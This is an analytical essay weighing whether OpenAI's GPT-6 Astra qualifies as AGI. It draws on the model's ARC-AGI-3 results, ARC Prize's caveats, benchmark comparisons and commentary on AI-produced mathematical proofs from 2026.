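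Nobody had told Astra any of this. It had to find the controls by clicking, see what changed, and decide which details mattered. Other notes from the same game record the current state, such as the level and the length of each mechanism, and a plan:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

A player who knows the current state and what each control does can predict the result of a series of clicks before making them. This is probably one reason Astra needed so few actions. Earlier models often failed at this step, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in cd82.

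Astra's score of 62.7% on the Standard harness is evidence that its notes affected its choices. In that setup, the only working of its own that the model carries forward is its visible replies, which include its notes, so the notes must have contained a good deal of useful information. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and more compact.

Brockman could also point to the model's breadth. Deep Blue did little besides play chess, while the model that worked out s5i5 can also fill in tax forms and lay out circuit boards. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Many people in 2019 would probably have called such a system general.

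### The designers' caveats

ARC Prize agrees with much of this. It wrote that ARC-AGI-3 required AI to build models of cause and effect and reach goals without specific instructions, and that "Astra clears this bar". In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result a meaningful step change. But the foundation gives three reasons for not calling Astra AGI.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It claims only that Astra's result is progress towards generalisation.

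The games are also much simpler than the real world. Their scope and format are tightly limited. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a careful player can often work out a rule with one experiment. A salesperson who tries a new pitch once and loses the customer has learned much less, because the customer might have left anyway. Each game also has a fixed goal, and the software detects when the player has reached it, whereas much real work involves deciding what would count as a good result.

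ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%.

### Is ARC Prize being consistent?

In spring 2026, ARC Prize said its new test would warn when true AGI arrived, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Every leading model scored below 1%, and the obvious interpretation was that AGI hadn't arrived. In September, Astra scored 99.9%, but ARC Prize declined to interpret that as AGI's arrival. Critics can fairly ask why the gap between people and AI counted as strong evidence about AGI only until it closed.

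Most of the asymmetry is justified, because learning simple new games is necessary for AGI by ARC Prize's definition but not sufficient. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against AGI than a high score is for it.

ARC Prize also warned about saturation before it had any high score to explain away. Chollet said in the spring that a rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize described Astra's result in similar terms, counting it as evidence but not as proof.

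The foundation has a weaker case about how much the low scores meant. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning in July, and probably did at launch too, so scores near zero partly reflected the loss of that reasoning. The conclusion that those models weren't AGI probably still holds, because Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games even with its memory intact. But the gap between people and AI was smaller than the scores of 100% and 1% suggested.

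The demand about the Standard harness also goes further than Chollet's argument in March, reported by The Decoder, that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance. The 99.9% score meets that condition because the Provider Adapter harness gives no such guidance.

Given its caveat about saturation, ARC Prize wouldn't declare AGI even after a perfect score under the Standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore help rule AGI out, but it can't establish that AGI has arrived. That limit is reasonable for a single test, but "will warn when AGI arrives" implied more (the wording may be Semafor's).

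Other models' scores are another reason for caution. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. If a near-perfect score were enough to show AGI, three companies would have built it within about ten weeks of each other. That is possible, but it would be a strange conclusion to draw from one set of 55 games.

### Who agreed with Brockman?

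ARC Prize's founders, Chollet and Mike Knoop, both reviewed its post on Astra before publication, so the refusal to call the model AGI presumably reflects their views. In December 2025, nine months before Astra, Knoop wrote in ARC Prize's review of that year's competition that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". Outsiders can't tell whether Astra contains such ideas, because OpenAI hasn't published in detail how the model works.

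The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was more impressed than usual. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), a post he labelled very tentative, accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He took Astra's notes as vindication of his years of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He didn't regard success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. He expected Astra to perform best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

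Marcus also wanted to see Astra attempt ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of them. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion started by the user gleem, reproduces the list. The tasks range from things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film, to things almost no one can do, such as writing a Pulitzer-level book.

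One of the ten items is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar, so Astra's result is real progress on that item. The result doesn't complete the item, because "almost any" game would include fast three-dimensional ones, and nothing in ARC-AGI-3 moves until the player acts.

The most prominent person to agree with Brockman was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said on 8 September that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang therefore had a large commercial interest in Astra's success. Semafor reported that, before Astra existed, both Huang and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had already said it was here.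 Huang's September statement is therefore little evidence of what Astra's results added.

Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. He proposed his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points, Business Today reported.

Independent support for Brockman is hard to find in the launch coverage. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI on the "end of one era, start of another", but the quotation appears under scientific discovery and doesn't mention AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "proto-AGI". He thought it might mark the beginning of an AGI era without being an AGI, which is fairly close to Brockman's more cautious statements.

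### How did Astra do on other tests?

If Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 came from a large gain in general ability, its scores should have risen on most other demanding tests too. According to OpenAI's launch post, they rose on many, but unevenly.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several programs | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
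| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary software | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, which fits Brockman's emphasis on computer use, but it still failed more than half of the test. On the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra was level with Sol and behind three Claude models.

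Live Science reported that Astra also ranked lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI's table includes the flat index score, although Live Science presented these findings as contradicting OpenAI's results. The two sets of results mostly cover different tasks. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving details from very long texts, compared with 73.8% for Sol.

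An average can stay flat when large gains in some areas are offset by losses in others, so the index doesn't negate Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. But it is evidence that Astra didn't improve at everything. A person who became dramatically better at learning would probably not get worse at customer support, but a model can, because its training may favour some kinds of task over others.

Artificial Analysis found large improvements in some areas, according to Live Science. In its tests, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and used about a third as many tokens as Sol on software engineering tasks.

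### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence for Brockman's view came after he spoke, when OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-produced results in mathematics and computer science in October. At a preview of Astra, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a great deal with them.

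On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

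*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's account, which credits both partners. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof applies one construction repeatedly, and Claude suggested a chain of √X steps for a sum over the whole numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

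This result is hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thought the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested.

That last condition limits what the proofs show about generality. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, much as an ARC-AGI-3 game can determine whether the player has won. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Astra's uneven results on workplace tests are consistent with that, though a different model produced the proof.

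ARC Prize made a related distinction in December. According to Faisal, it said AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, using the planning, memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3 tests. It plans to test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas, with its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4.

I doubt this line is as clear as ARC Prize suggests. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude have already invented something. Mathematicians will have a clearer idea of how much of the invention was Claude's once they have understood the argument.

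Claude is Anthropic's model, so the proof isn't one of Astra's results. It supports the claim that AI entered a new era in 2026 much better than the claim that Astra was the first AGI. Astra's documented contribution at launch was to two results on gaps between prime numbers, which were impressive but much smaller advances.

### Was Astra an AGI by ARC Prize's definition?

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With its memory features on, Astra met the efficiency requirement for one kind of skill, at least if its earlier training isn't counted. Nobody has shown that it meets the requirement for every skill a human can acquire.

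Workplace tests measure how well a model does a job now, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI is about how quickly it could learn the job. Astra's disappointing results on these tests are therefore less decisive evidence against AGI than they look, since a capable new employee might also do the job badly in the first hour. A fair comparison would give Astra and a group of new recruits the same few weeks of practice and feedback, then measure how much each had improved.

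Astra would probably do badly in that comparison, because people keep what they learn from month to month, while a model's parameters don't change as it works. Astra can partly make up for this with notes, and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex it can keep them when its context window fills up and search its earlier work. But its score of 62.7% under the Standard harness suggests that relying on its own notes was still a weakness in September, and a month of office work involves far more to remember than a game does.

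Under this definition, Astra was probably not an AGI, though its results should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that it was, and they removed one specific reason for thinking it wasn't.

### Was it an AGI by OpenAI's definition?

Under the Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", the answer is more clearly no. ARC-AGI-3 provides almost no evidence about whether a system meets that definition, so the evidence has to come from tests of work.

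The most relevant benchmark is GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, but OpenAI reported no result for Astra on it, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. Astra ranked below its predecessor on the version that Artificial Analysis runs. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't settle whether AGI had arrived, because OpenAI gives no human score to compare it with.

Much paid work is also physical. Astra can operate a computer but can't fit a boiler or lift a patient, so to outperform people at most economically valuable work, it would have to outperform them at nearly all desk work. Its uneven results make that very unlikely. Some readers of the Charter may think that only desk work should count. The results so far don't show that Astra meets that easier standard either, but they don't rule it out, because there are no human scores to compare them with.

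Reporters have attributed looser definitions of AGI to OpenAI. The Next Web's version, "generally smarter than humans", sets no test or threshold. Someone could reasonably say that the best models of late 2026 qualify if judged mainly on mathematics and programming, but not if judged on running an office for a month. Brockman's "I think we're there" is easiest to defend under a definition like this, under which no ARC-AGI-3 score could prove him right or wrong.
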